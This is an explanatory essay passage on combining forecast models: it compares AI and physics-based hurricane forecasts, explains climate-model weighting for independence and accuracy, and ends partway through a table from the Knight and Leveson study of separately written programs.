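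The best individual model over the three years was the physics-based one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). At most lead times, its skill was about 5 percentage points lower than that of the official forecast and the consensus aids. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of CLIPER5, a simple formula that uses only past storms and the current storm's motion. A drop from 70 to 65 percent skill increases a forecast's error by a sixth, from 30 to 35 percent of CLIPER5's error.

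### The 2025 season

NHC used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues report these average track errors for that season, in nautical miles (one is 1.15 miles). The plain consensus is TVCA in the Atlantic and its equivalent, TVCE, in the eastern Pacific.

| Basin and hours ahead | Official | DeepMind | HCCA | Plain consensus | ECMWF physics model |
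|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 36.2 | 37.8 |
| Atlantic, 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
| Atlantic, 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic, 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 139.6 | 126.2 |
| Atlantic, 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 189.7 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 24 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 35.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 48 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 54.0 |
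| Eastern Pacific, 72 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 96 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Eastern Pacific, 120 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 128.3 | 136.1 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours. Its skill was only slightly higher, about 78 percent against 74 percent at 48 hours, but its errors in distance were 15 to 18 percent smaller from 24 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind beat the official forecast and every consensus aid from 48 to 120 hours, and its error at 96 hours was 27 percent smaller than the official one.

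The official forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts during the season, so their accuracy is partly due to its model. The consensus aids did not yet include the model, so they are a more independent benchmark for it.

Averaging the older models still worked about as well as expected. In the eastern Pacific, the plain consensus had a smaller error than every physics-based model in the comparison at every lead time. In the Atlantic, ECMWF's model had a smaller error than the consensus at 12, 96 and 120 hours. DeepMind's model beat the consensus in nearly every case because it was so much more accurate than the models being averaged.

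The Atlantic sample is small, though, with 193 forecasts at 12 hours and only 59 at 120 hours. It leaves out the first two storms because DeepMind's forecasts were not yet available. Successive forecasts of one storm also tend to have similar errors, so the 59 forecasts provide far less evidence than 59 independent ones would. Hurricane Melissa alone raised the GFS model's Atlantic track errors at four to seven days by roughly 20 to 30 percent, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

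DeepMind had less of an advantage in predicting wind speed. In the Atlantic, its intensity errors were slightly smaller than the official ones from 36 to 60 hours, equal at 72, and larger at the other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, both the official forecast and HCCA beat it at every lead time. The pattern was the same for Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* rates DeepMind's track forecasts for the storm as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. The official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than those of any model up to 96 hours ahead.

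### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead on track grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined, up to September 6. DeepMind had the smallest track errors of any publicly available model in the comparison, and at five days it beat the official forecast by as much as 30 percent. On intensity, it did only about as well as the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate.

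These figures probably come mainly from Pacific storms. The Atlantic had only 10 named storms all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and its one hurricane, Isaias, did not form until October.

Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, on October 9. The physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm hitting farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the weather company HurriLab, which scored whole ensembles on accuracy and spread. DeepMind's ensemble did best on track, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service, with the physics-based ensembles far behind. Three days ahead, DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the European and American physics-based ensembles put landfall too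 far west and at least a day too late.

Different organizations on different continents built the two physics-based ensembles, but their forecasts for Isaias had much the same error. Averaging them would have kept that error, and averaging them with the AI models would have put the landfall between the two groups' predictions. Early guidance for Hurricane Imelda in 2025 was similarly split between two possible paths. Reinhart notes that NHC's early forecasts brought the storm closer to the southeastern US coast than it came. When models split like this, their mean can be a path that few of them predict.

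NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that DeepMind did worse than the official forecast on the strength of Isaias. An institution that followed the best model in 2026 would therefore have needed one model for a storm's track and another for its strength.

Several of the people who score DeepMind's model have also worked on it. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, who led NHC's verification, co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, as did Franklin and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett. Hogsett previously led the introduction of AI models at NHC, and NHC has a research agreement with Google. These ties are less worrying than they would be for a test on past storms, because NHC received the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. NHC also published results in which its own forecast did worse.

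### How DeepMind's model makes its members

The forecast that NHC calls GDMI is the mean of 50 DeepMind forecasts, so the "single model" in these comparisons is an ensemble. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called a functional generative network. The network takes two successive snapshots of the world's weather and predicts the weather six hours later. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and repeats this to forecast up to 15 days ahead.

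The members differ for two reasons. First, each member draws 32 random numbers at every step, which slightly change the calculations throughout the network. The same 32 numbers apply everywhere on the globe, so the changes tend to produce a coherent alternative weather pattern instead of unrelated noise at each location. Second, DeepMind trained four copies of the network separately, each from different random starting values. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that two of the copies supply 13 members each and the other two supply 12 each. A larger version for 2026 has 1,000 members, which should represent rare outcomes, such as a storm suddenly strengthening, better.

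The training rewards useful disagreement between the two forecasts the network makes for each training case. The network's score is their average distance from the outcome minus half the distance between them, and lower is better. If the true wind speed is 50 knots, two forecasts of 40 score 10, forecasts of 40 and 44 score 8 − 2 = 6, and forecasts of 40 and 60 score 10 − 10 = 0. If both forecasts fall on the same side of the outcome, the score equals the error of the nearer one, so moving the other farther away doesn't improve the score. For example, forecasts of 40 and 20 score 20 − 10 = 10, the same as two forecasts of 40.

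Alet and colleagues acknowledge that averaging 50 members gives DeepMind's model some advantage over models that run once. But averaging cannot explain most of the lead, because the physics-based American ensemble, which has 31 members, had an average error of 68.4 nautical miles at 48 hours in the 2025 Atlantic season, compared with 41.4 for DeepMind's model.

Alet, Price and colleagues call their use of four copies "multi-model ensembling". It offers much less protection than models from different builders would, because the copies have the same design, training data and starting snapshots. Training them separately can average out random effects of training, but an error in the data is likely to affect all four.

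### Why some AI models underestimate strong winds

ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, is an example of how training data can cause such an error. In 2025 it predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model did, but its intensity forecasts were no better than those from a simple formula based on past storms. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AIFS underestimated wind speeds by an average of almost 29 knots that year. An error of that size would make a 100-knot major hurricane appear in the forecast as a minimal one of about 71 knots.

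Part of the problem is the historical weather data. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF produced by combining old observations with one of its physics-based models. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a compact ring around its centre, and ERA5 blurs them because its grid points are about 31 kilometres apart. Even a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore make intense storms too weak.

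The way ECMWF trained the model made this worse. Suppose a storm with 100-knot winds is equally likely to be at either of two places, and the other will be calm. Predicting 100 knots at one and zero at the other gives a total squared error of either zero or 20,000, which averages 10,000. Predicting 50 knots at both always gives 5,000. A model trained to produce one forecast with the smallest squared error therefore learns to predict weaker winds over a wider area when a storm's position is uncertain. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that training the model on several forecast steps in a row, as ECMWF does for the live version, improved tracks but left intensity far too low. A version that skipped this stage kept most of the gain in track accuracy and had much less intensity bias.

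In August 2026 ECMWF presented a correction for AIFS's storm intensity forecasts that leaves AIFS unchanged. Two smaller machine-learning models use its forecast of a storm and the surrounding atmosphere to estimate the likely error in the predicted intensity. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained them on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested them on storms from 2025. The bias shrank from almost −29 knots to about −2, and the average error fell by roughly a factor of three, to around 11 knots, which is statistically indistinguishable from the error of Google's model. For rapidly strengthening storms, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23. These results come from past storms, and in August the correction was still a prototype that had yet to be tested live.

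DeepMind also trained on ERA5, but it added historical records of nearly 5,000 storms, including their maximum winds, and had the network predict those winds directly. This seems to be why its intensity forecasts succeeded. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared the ordinary wind maps from DeepMind's method with those from GenCast, an older DeepMind model trained with a different technique. At short and intermediate lead times, both underestimated peak winds in tropical cyclones by similar amounts. In *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) found a persistent intensity bias across seven machine-learning models for cyclones outside the tropics.

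Averaging such models would leave most of the bias in place. ECMWF removed it by comparing its forecasts with the storms' recorded strength, which HCCA also does in a simpler way. How Google DeepMind's model gets good intensity forecasts from a 28-kilometre grid is still an open research question, according to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026).

### Accurate forecasts that jump around

Emergency managers need a forecast that is both accurate and reasonably steady. They can't plan an evacuation if the predicted track puts an island in danger at noon, out of it at six and back in at midnight. NHC's forecasters therefore prefer to wait for signs that a shift in the models is a real trend and then adjust the forecast gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy to keep it steady.

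Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western Hawaiian islands in September 2026, shows the trade-off. Its track shifted well to the east during the 72 hours before its closest approach. Local 10 reports that DeepMind had substantially smaller track errors than any competitor, including the official forecast, but its predictions initially jumped around. The official forecast moved steadily eastward, and Franklin judged that it settled on the right track sooner than DeepMind, with steadier timing.

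A steady forecast can also be slow to correct an error. If forecasters move the track east in small steps for three days, the early forecasts were too far west, and someone could have guessed the direction of the next change. A forecast that jumps back and forth has a different fault, since at least some of the movement is noise. Franklin's plots suggest that DeepMind's forecasts had more noise and NHC's had more delay, although one hurricane is not enough to tell which is worse.

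Much of NHC's steadiness must come from its forecasters, and pooling models does not seem to be the main source. Cangialosi and colleagues compared how much Atlantic forecasts for around four and five days ahead changed from one cycle to the next in 2023–25. The official forecast was more consistent than both HCCA and TVCA, even though TVCA was about as accurate. Forecasters could apply the same restraint to a single model, for instance by averaging DeepMind's last two or three runs, though this would mean relying partly on older information.

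### Following the best model or keeping many

The case for following DeepMind's model on hurricane tracks is now fairly strong. It has led for two seasons, and its margin over the official forecast reached 27 percent in one basin in 2025 and about 30 percent across all basins by September 2026. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The extra day would give officials much more time to evacuate people.

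The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, which it updated on June 1, 2026, still advises the public that official forecasts have smaller errors on average than any individual model. That was true for years, but the 2025 track results contradict it at most lead times.

NHC still has good reasons to keep the other models. Hogsett and Santos point out in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology* that the best model often changes from one season to the next. Hogsett also argues in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors, and that the physics-based ones did better for some storms in 2025. The two types also made different errors for Isaias, but there the physics-based models would have made the track forecast worse. HCCA's lead on intensity in 2026 is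 better evidence for keeping many models, because its listed members do not include DeepMind.

Other AI models may add less variety than you would expect from how many there are. NHC lists seven AI forecasts from three builders (Google, ECMWF and the US weather service), and the models behind all seven were trained partly on ERA5. If DeepMind's model failed because of something missing from ERA5, the others could easily fail too. A good physics-based forecast would then be a more useful second opinion than an eighth AI forecast, even if it were less accurate on average.

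Some of the consensus aids now include DeepMind's forecasts. In April 2026, *New Publication* (2026), from CIRA, a research institute that works with NHC, described work to add them to both the plain aids and HCCA. NHC's June list includes DeepMind among the six members of the plain track consensus and the eight members of a plain intensity consensus, but not among the 11 members of HCCA. According to the abstract of DeepMind's *Nature* paper, quoted in the newsletter post *WeatherNext*, adding the model to a weighted consensus "substantially improves its skill".

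A better consensus may still be worse than DeepMind alone. Suppose the other five members of the plain consensus together have an error of 60 nautical miles at 48 hours, as the Atlantic consensus did in 2025, and DeepMind has 41. Bates and Granger's formula then gives these approximate errors for the combination, if one treats the average distances as typical errors and ignores bias:

| Error correlation | DeepMind gets one-sixth | DeepMind gets half | Best possible weights |
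|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53 | 41 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 55 | 46 | 41 |

Adding DeepMind as one of six equal members reduces the consensus's error by several miles, but the consensus remains much less accurate than DeepMind alone. With an error correlation of 0.6, even the best weights give almost no improvement over DeepMind alone. HCCA would be a better model to combine with DeepMind, because its error at 48 hours was only 52.5. With well-chosen weights, the two together would be more accurate than DeepMind alone if their error correlation were below about 0.79. NHC's verification gives each model's average error but not these correlations, which NHC could calculate from the same forecasts.

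For now, the forecasters use their judgement to make this choice for each storm, and NHC is responsible for the result. That is harder when they cannot follow how a model produced its forecast. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists are uneasy about a right answer when they don't know why it is right. Forecasters also have less control over when the system changes. In September 2025, in the middle of the season, Google updated the software that locates storms in its forecasts.

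Google reduced this dependence in August 2026 by releasing the code and trained weights of the hurricane model it ran in 2025. If Google withdrew its forecasts, NHC or a university could run that version. They would still need a new snapshot of the world's weather every six hours. DeepMind gets its snapshots from ECMWF, which produces them with its physics-based model.

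## Climate projections from models that share code

The National Hurricane Center can score a five-day track forecast within a week, but governments have to decide on emissions cuts and sea walls before anyone can score the forecasts for 2100 that those decisions depend on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for the world's governments, and its *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) acknowledges that its assessment of long-term projections will "remain fundamentally limited" for this reason.

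The IPCC reports that climate models since about 1970 have projected global warming in reasonable agreement with observations, once the projections are corrected for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gases and other influences. This agreement supports climate modelling as a whole, but it is little help in choosing among today's models, because their builders already knew the temperature record.

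### One model, one vote

Most climate projections come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in the 1990s. Gavin Schmidt explains in *CMIP5 simulations* (2011) that the modelling community proposed and designed the project itself. Each group runs its own model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice through the same experiments. The model first simulates the past, from about 1850, and then the future under several shared emissions scenarios. The results for the future are called projections because each holds only if the world follows its scenario. The IPCC's 2013 report used results from the fifth phase, CMIP5, and its 2021 report used results from CMIP6. CMIP7 is under way.

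Any institution with the means and the interest can contribute a model, and nobody selects the models to differ from one another, so researchers call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". The IPCC usually took one run from each model and gave every model the same weight, which climate scientists call model democracy. Taking one run matters because some groups submit far more runs than others. *ClimateSet* (2023), a collection of CMIP6 data for machine learning, counts up to 97 runs for one model and a single run for others.

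A good argument for equal weights was that the multi-model mean usually matches the observed climate better than any single model. Models differ in what they simulate well. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) cites two studies from 2008 in which the ranking of the models changed considerably from one variable to another. An IPCC explainer republished by MetLink (2020) likewise states that no model is clearly the best overall.

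However, a good match with today's climate does not guarantee a good projection. Two models can behave alike today and still respond very differently to more carbon dioxide, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, the main review of this subject. The models may behave alike today because their builders checked them against the same observations.

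### Shared parts and family trees

Building a climate model takes years, so groups borrow from each other. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, list the parts of the CMIP5 models. These are six of them:

| Model | Country | Atmosphere | Land | Ocean | Sea ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCSM4 | US | CAM4 | CLM4 | POP2 | CICE4 |
| CESM1-BGC | US | CAM4 | CLM4 | POP2 | CICE4 |
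| NorESM1-M | Norway | CAM4 | CLM4 | MICOM | CICE |
| BNU-ESM | China | CAM3.5 | CLM/BNU | MOM4.1 | CICE4.1 |
| ACCESS1-0 | Australia | HadGEM2 | MOSES | MOM4.1 | CICE4.1 |
| GFDL-ESM2M | US | GFDL-AM2.1 | LM3 | MOM4.1 | SIS |

The two models at the top have the same four parts. Australia's ACCESS1-0 combines British atmosphere and land-surface models with American ocean and sea-ice models. Ten models from the US, Norway and China use versions of one American land model, CLM. The borrowing continued in CMIP6, where ACCESS-CM2 has the same atmosphere model as Britain's HadGEM3 models.

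A list of shared parts does not show how much the sharing affects the results. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) compared what the models produced. It measured how much each pair of models differed in its patterns of temperature or rainfall, then built a family tree by joining the most similar models, then the most similar groups. Models from the same institution were close together on the tree, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere component. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) extended the tree to CMIP5. Most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with other groups' models. The new models were therefore not independent of one another or of the older ones, although they agreed better with observations.

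Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Julien Boé that connected the two approaches. Boé counted the parts that models had in common and found that even one identical part made two models' results measurably more alike. No type of part mattered more than the others. The count relied on version numbers, which each modelling group assigns in its own way, and much of the source code is not public.

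Models from the same institution are not always similar. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) includes a family tree of 33 CMIP6 models, in which the two from Japan's MIROC group were the most independent, even of each other. Updating some parts and the tuning seems to have been enough to make them behave differently.

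### Weights for accuracy and independence

Brunner and colleagues used the distances between models to replace equal votes with weights. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / [1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)]

where the sum runs over all the other models. The top of the fraction shrinks as the model's fit to observations gets worse. The bottom is roughly the number of copies of the model in the ensemble, counting the model itself as one. An identical model adds 1 to it and a very different model adds almost nothing. The constants σ_D and σ_S, which Brunner and colleagues set at 0.43 and 0.54, determine how far away a model must be to count as inaccurate or as different. Finally, one rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

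Suppose models A and B are near-copies that project 5°C of warming, and model C, built separately, projects 3.5°C. A and B are 0.1 apart, and C is 1.2 from each. The denominator of the fraction is 1 + 0.966 + 0.007 = 1.973 for both A and B, and 1 + 0.007 + 0.007 = 1.014 for C. If A and B are each 0.5 from the observations and C is 0.4 from them, the numerator is 0.259 for both A and B, and 0.421 for C.

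| | Equal votes | Independence only | Independence and fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| Weight of B | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| Weight of C | 33% | 49% | 61% |
| Mean warming | 4.5°C | 4.3°C | 4.1°C |

The discount for copying gives A and B together about the same influence as C. The small difference in fit then moves the mean further in the same direction, by almost as much as the discount did.

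To check the discount, Brunner and colleagues entered one run of an existing model as if it were a new model. When they did this with MIROC6, which has no close relatives, the original's weight fell by almost half, as it should. When they did it with a German model that has many relatives, the original's weight fell by only about 20 percent, and several other models lost weight too. Nearly all of those models share parts with the German model, but one has no obvious connection to it.

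Giving more weight to models that fit past observations is riskier, because there are no observations of 2100 to test the projections against. Brunner and colleagues tested the method by treating each of 27 CMIP5 models in turn as the real world. They calculated the weights from that model's climate in 1980–2014 and compared the weighted CMIP6 projection with that model's later warming. The typical projection improved by 12 to 22 percent, depending on the scenario and period, but about 15 percent of the cases got worse. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that a weighting method can pass such a test and still fail on the real planet, because any defect that all the models share is also in the model treated as the real world.

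Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which choosing models for accuracy, without considering how similar they were, sometimes gave a worse mean than choosing them at random. This is probably because, as in the earlier arithmetic, adding a model whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' can improve the mean substantially. For the US National Climate Assessment, Sanderson and colleagues found that weighting models for both skill and independence changed the projections only moderately, partly because the two adjustments offset each other.

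The IPCC concluded in 2021 that no universal, robust weighting method was available, and it still weighted the models equally for most quantities. According to *ClimateBench v2.0*, there is still no consensus on how observations of the present climate can constrain projections in general, and rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extremes remain especially difficult. CMIP7's Rapid Evaluation Framework compares models with observations to evaluate their simulations of the past, not to weight their projections.

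Researchers keep proposing new ways to weight climate models. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights each CMIP6 model by how well it predicts observations kept out of the fitting, which guards against rewarding a model for a lucky fit. This doesn't by itself correct for duplicate models, since Sanderson and colleagues had noted that submitting an identical model twice changes the result of such methods.

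### The models that ran hot

Giving every model equal weight caused a visible problem in CMIP6. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was above 5°C in 18 percent of CMIP6 models, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), and 27 percent of CMIP6 models were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. Yet studies of past warming, ancient climates and individual physical processes had narrowed the likely range, and the IPCC put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at only about 5 percent. The very sensitive models also tended to reproduce the historical temperature record poorly.

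Some of the models that projected high warming were closely related. Brunner and colleagues found two versions of Canada's CanESM5 practically indistinguishable, and their method gave CanESM5 less than a twentieth of the weight it would have had if all models counted equally. Under very high emissions, their weighting lowered the mean projected warming between 1995–2014 and the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C.

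The IPCC used a mixture of methods for global temperature. It began with three studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to agree with observed past warming, and averaged their results. Separately, it ran an emulator, a very simple climate model with two layers, using its own estimates of climate sensitivity. The final figures give half the weight to the adjusted CMIP6 results and half to the emulator. These are the raw and final projections for 2081–2100, in °C above the 1850–1900 average:

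| Emissions scenario | Raw CMIP6 mean and 5–95% range | IPCC's best estimate and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

The top of the range changed most, falling by 0.8°C under very high emissions while the bottom fell by 0.3°C. The sensitive models accounted for only about half of the extra warming projected in CMIP6 compared with CMIP5. The rest came from the new scenarios, which had a stronger heating effect than the old ones they nominally matched.

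The IPCC has high confidence in these figures because its methods gave consistent results, but the methods are not fully independent. The adjustment of the CMIP6 projections and the emulator's sensitivity estimates both rely partly on observed warming since the nineteenth century. The evidence from ancient climates and physical processes is more independent, and it probably contributed more to narrowing the range.

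The IPCC was responsible for the result and published each step, but the method produced little beyond a global average temperature. Someone planning for floods or harvests in one region still had to use the raw models. In the *Nature* comment *Climate simulations* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged researchers to stop averaging all the models and suggested keeping only those whose short-term sensitivity falls within the IPCC's likely range. This approach closely reproduces the official temperatures but discards 40 percent of the models. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) replied in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*.

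There are good reasons to keep hot models. Hausfather and colleagues accept in a Carbon Brief article that such models are useful for studying unlikely but very harmful outcomes. A model can also be wrong about the speed of global warming but right about something else, such as drought risk in the American Southwest, which is largely unrelated to a model's sensitivity.

Planners can keep all the models by comparing their projections at 2°C of warming, whatever year each model reaches it. A hot model reaches 2°C earlier, but its rainfall patterns at that level can still be informative. Planners then need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2°C, which the IPCC's assessment provides.

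### What the spread means

People often treat the spread of model projections as a range of uncertainty. Whether this is justified depends on how the models relate to the truth, and climate scientists have two main views of that relationship.

In the "truth plus error" view, the models scatter around the true climate, each with its own unrelated error, so the mean of enough models would be almost exactly right. In the other view, the truth is like one more draw from the same distribution as the models. Even if the models centre on 4.8°C, the real planet is no more likely to be at the centre than any one model is.

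In the second picture, even fully independent models have correlated errors. If the models and the truth vary independently, each with variance s², then a model's error (its projection minus the truth) has variance 2s². Any two models' errors are measured against the same truth, so they have a covariance of s² and a correlation of 0.5. Abramowitz and colleagues report that two groups of researchers arrived at this figure. A correlation of 0.5 between climate models' errors is therefore not necessarily a sign of shared code.

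The error variance of the mean in this picture is s²(1 + 1/N), so adding models can at most halve the squared error of a typical single model. This fits the observed results. The mean is usually more accurate than the individual models, but the mean of the CMIP3 models did not keep getting closer to the observations as the ensemble grew.

The choice of picture makes a large difference to the stated uncertainty. The raw CMIP6 range under very high emissions corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9°C. With 30 models and bell-shaped distributions, the 90 percent range around the mean would be:

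| Assumption | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Truth plus error | ±0.3°C |
| Truth as one more draw | ±1.5°C |
| Models' 5–95% range has only a 66% chance of containing the truth | ±2.6°C |

The last row is the IPCC's default for quantities where it has no better evidence. It assumes that the truth may lie outside the models' range more often than the spread suggests, because the models leave some things out. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) had argued that the spread most likely understates the real uncertainty, since the models are similar and share defects. For global temperature in CMIP6, however, the raw spread seems to have overstated the uncertainty, at least at the high end.

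Part of the spread in an ensemble of climate projections comes from flaws in the models, and part comes from chance, because the climate is chaotic and a decade that is warm in one run may be cool in another. Better models would reduce only the spread that comes from flaws, since even a perfect model would not match the timing of these swings.

### Whether agreement is evidence

Agreement among climate models is weak evidence if they would have agreed even if they were wrong. The IPCC's maps mark a projected change as robust if at least two-thirds of the models show a change larger than natural variability and at least 80 percent agree on its direction. Suppose eight of ten models project a wetter climate for a region, which meets the 80 percent threshold. If five of those eight share an atmosphere component and are counted as one model, only four of six agree, and the projection no longer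 meets the threshold. The IPCC notes that its maps usually don't account for shared components and may therefore give a biased picture of agreement.

Shared code affects some projections more than others. One study treated any two CMIP5 models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as a single model. According to the IPCC, this substantially changed how much the models agreed about the future of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It changed the mean and range of projected global warming by much less than 0.1°C.

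Similar results can also be a good sign. Abramowitz and colleagues observe that models should agree about processes that scientists have measured well, so independence is desirable only where observations leave uncertainty. If two models reach the same answer through different mechanisms, their agreement is stronger evidence than usual, but a formula based only on results could treat them as copies. One weighting scheme listed in the 2026 paper on Bayesian averaging is particularly prone to this error because it gives less weight to models with similar projections of the future. The scheme would stop a large family of models from dominating, but it could also reduce the weight of accurate models built by separate teams.

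### Whether AI climate models add independent votes

AI climate models learn from data instead of sharing physics code as many CMIP models do, but many of them learn from the same data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes an intercomparison for AI models that requires every entry to train on reanalysis, the same kind of reconstructed weather record that the AI hurricane models used. This requirement makes it easier to see which differences come from the models' design, but it also gives the models a common source of error. The project also supplies past sea surface temperatures, so it does not test whether the models can predict how much the oceans will warm.

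The two best-known AI climate models, ACE2 and NeuralGCM, have a similar overlap because both were trained on ERA5 data. ACE2 is a neural network, while NeuralGCM combines a conventional core that computes the air's motion with learned components. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) compares them partly because of their shared training data. It cautions that neither is guaranteed to get regional trends right, even for the period it was trained on.

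A warmer world is a harder test because the records contain no examples of it. *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming* (2025) warmed the sea surface by the same amount everywhere and compared ACE2, NeuralGCM and a third AI model, cBottle, with a physics-based American model. The AI models reproduced much of that model's response, especially for rainfall, but some departed from well-established physics in how much the land warmed and how much energy the planet radiated to space. These errors differ from those of the CMIP models, but they may be too large for the AI models to improve an average.

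The weighting formula would not detect this weakness. Brunner and colleagues measured each model's fit against two reanalyses, one of which was ERA5. An AI model trained on ERA5 would score well because it would be tested partly on its own training data, and its output might also differ from that of every CMIP model. It could then receive a large weight for projections of a climate unlike any in its training data. A fairer test would score it on years or conditions left out of its training.

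Other AI models learn from the CMIP simulations, which do include much warmer climates. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) presents an emulator trained on 32 CMIP6 models and ERA5. To test it, its developers sorted the CMIP6 models into 13 families, withheld one family's future projections at a time, and had the emulator predict them. According to the paper, this measures how well the emulator handles an unfamiliar family of models, not how well it would predict the real world. The families are only approximate because the developers defined them by the first four letters of each model's name, which would separate ACCESS-CM2 from the HadGEM3 models even though they share an atmosphere model.

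Such emulators are fast, so they can produce many more runs than the original models and give a better estimate of chance variation. But they cannot correct a flaw shared by all the models they were trained on. An accurate emulator of a model that overestimates warming will overestimate it too, and counting the emulator as a new member of the ensemble would give that model double weight.

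## Software written separately to the same specification

Climate modellers borrow code from one another, which may explain the errors their models share. Software engineers have tested whether programs written without any borrowing also share errors. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without contact. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer. Researchers can check these answers straight away, which they can't do with climate projections, and count how often the versions fail together.

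If three versions of a program each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that already used a pair of separately written programs, one controlling the Airbus A310's wing slats and flaps and the other controlling Swedish State Railways' signals around Gothenburg. Two programs cannot form a majority, so a disagreement disconnected the Airbus system and turned the railway signals red.

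### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 mostly geometrical conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

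The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimate that a million inputs represent about twenty years of real use.

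The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would:

| Programs failing on the same input | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 127 inputs | 1,255 inputs |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

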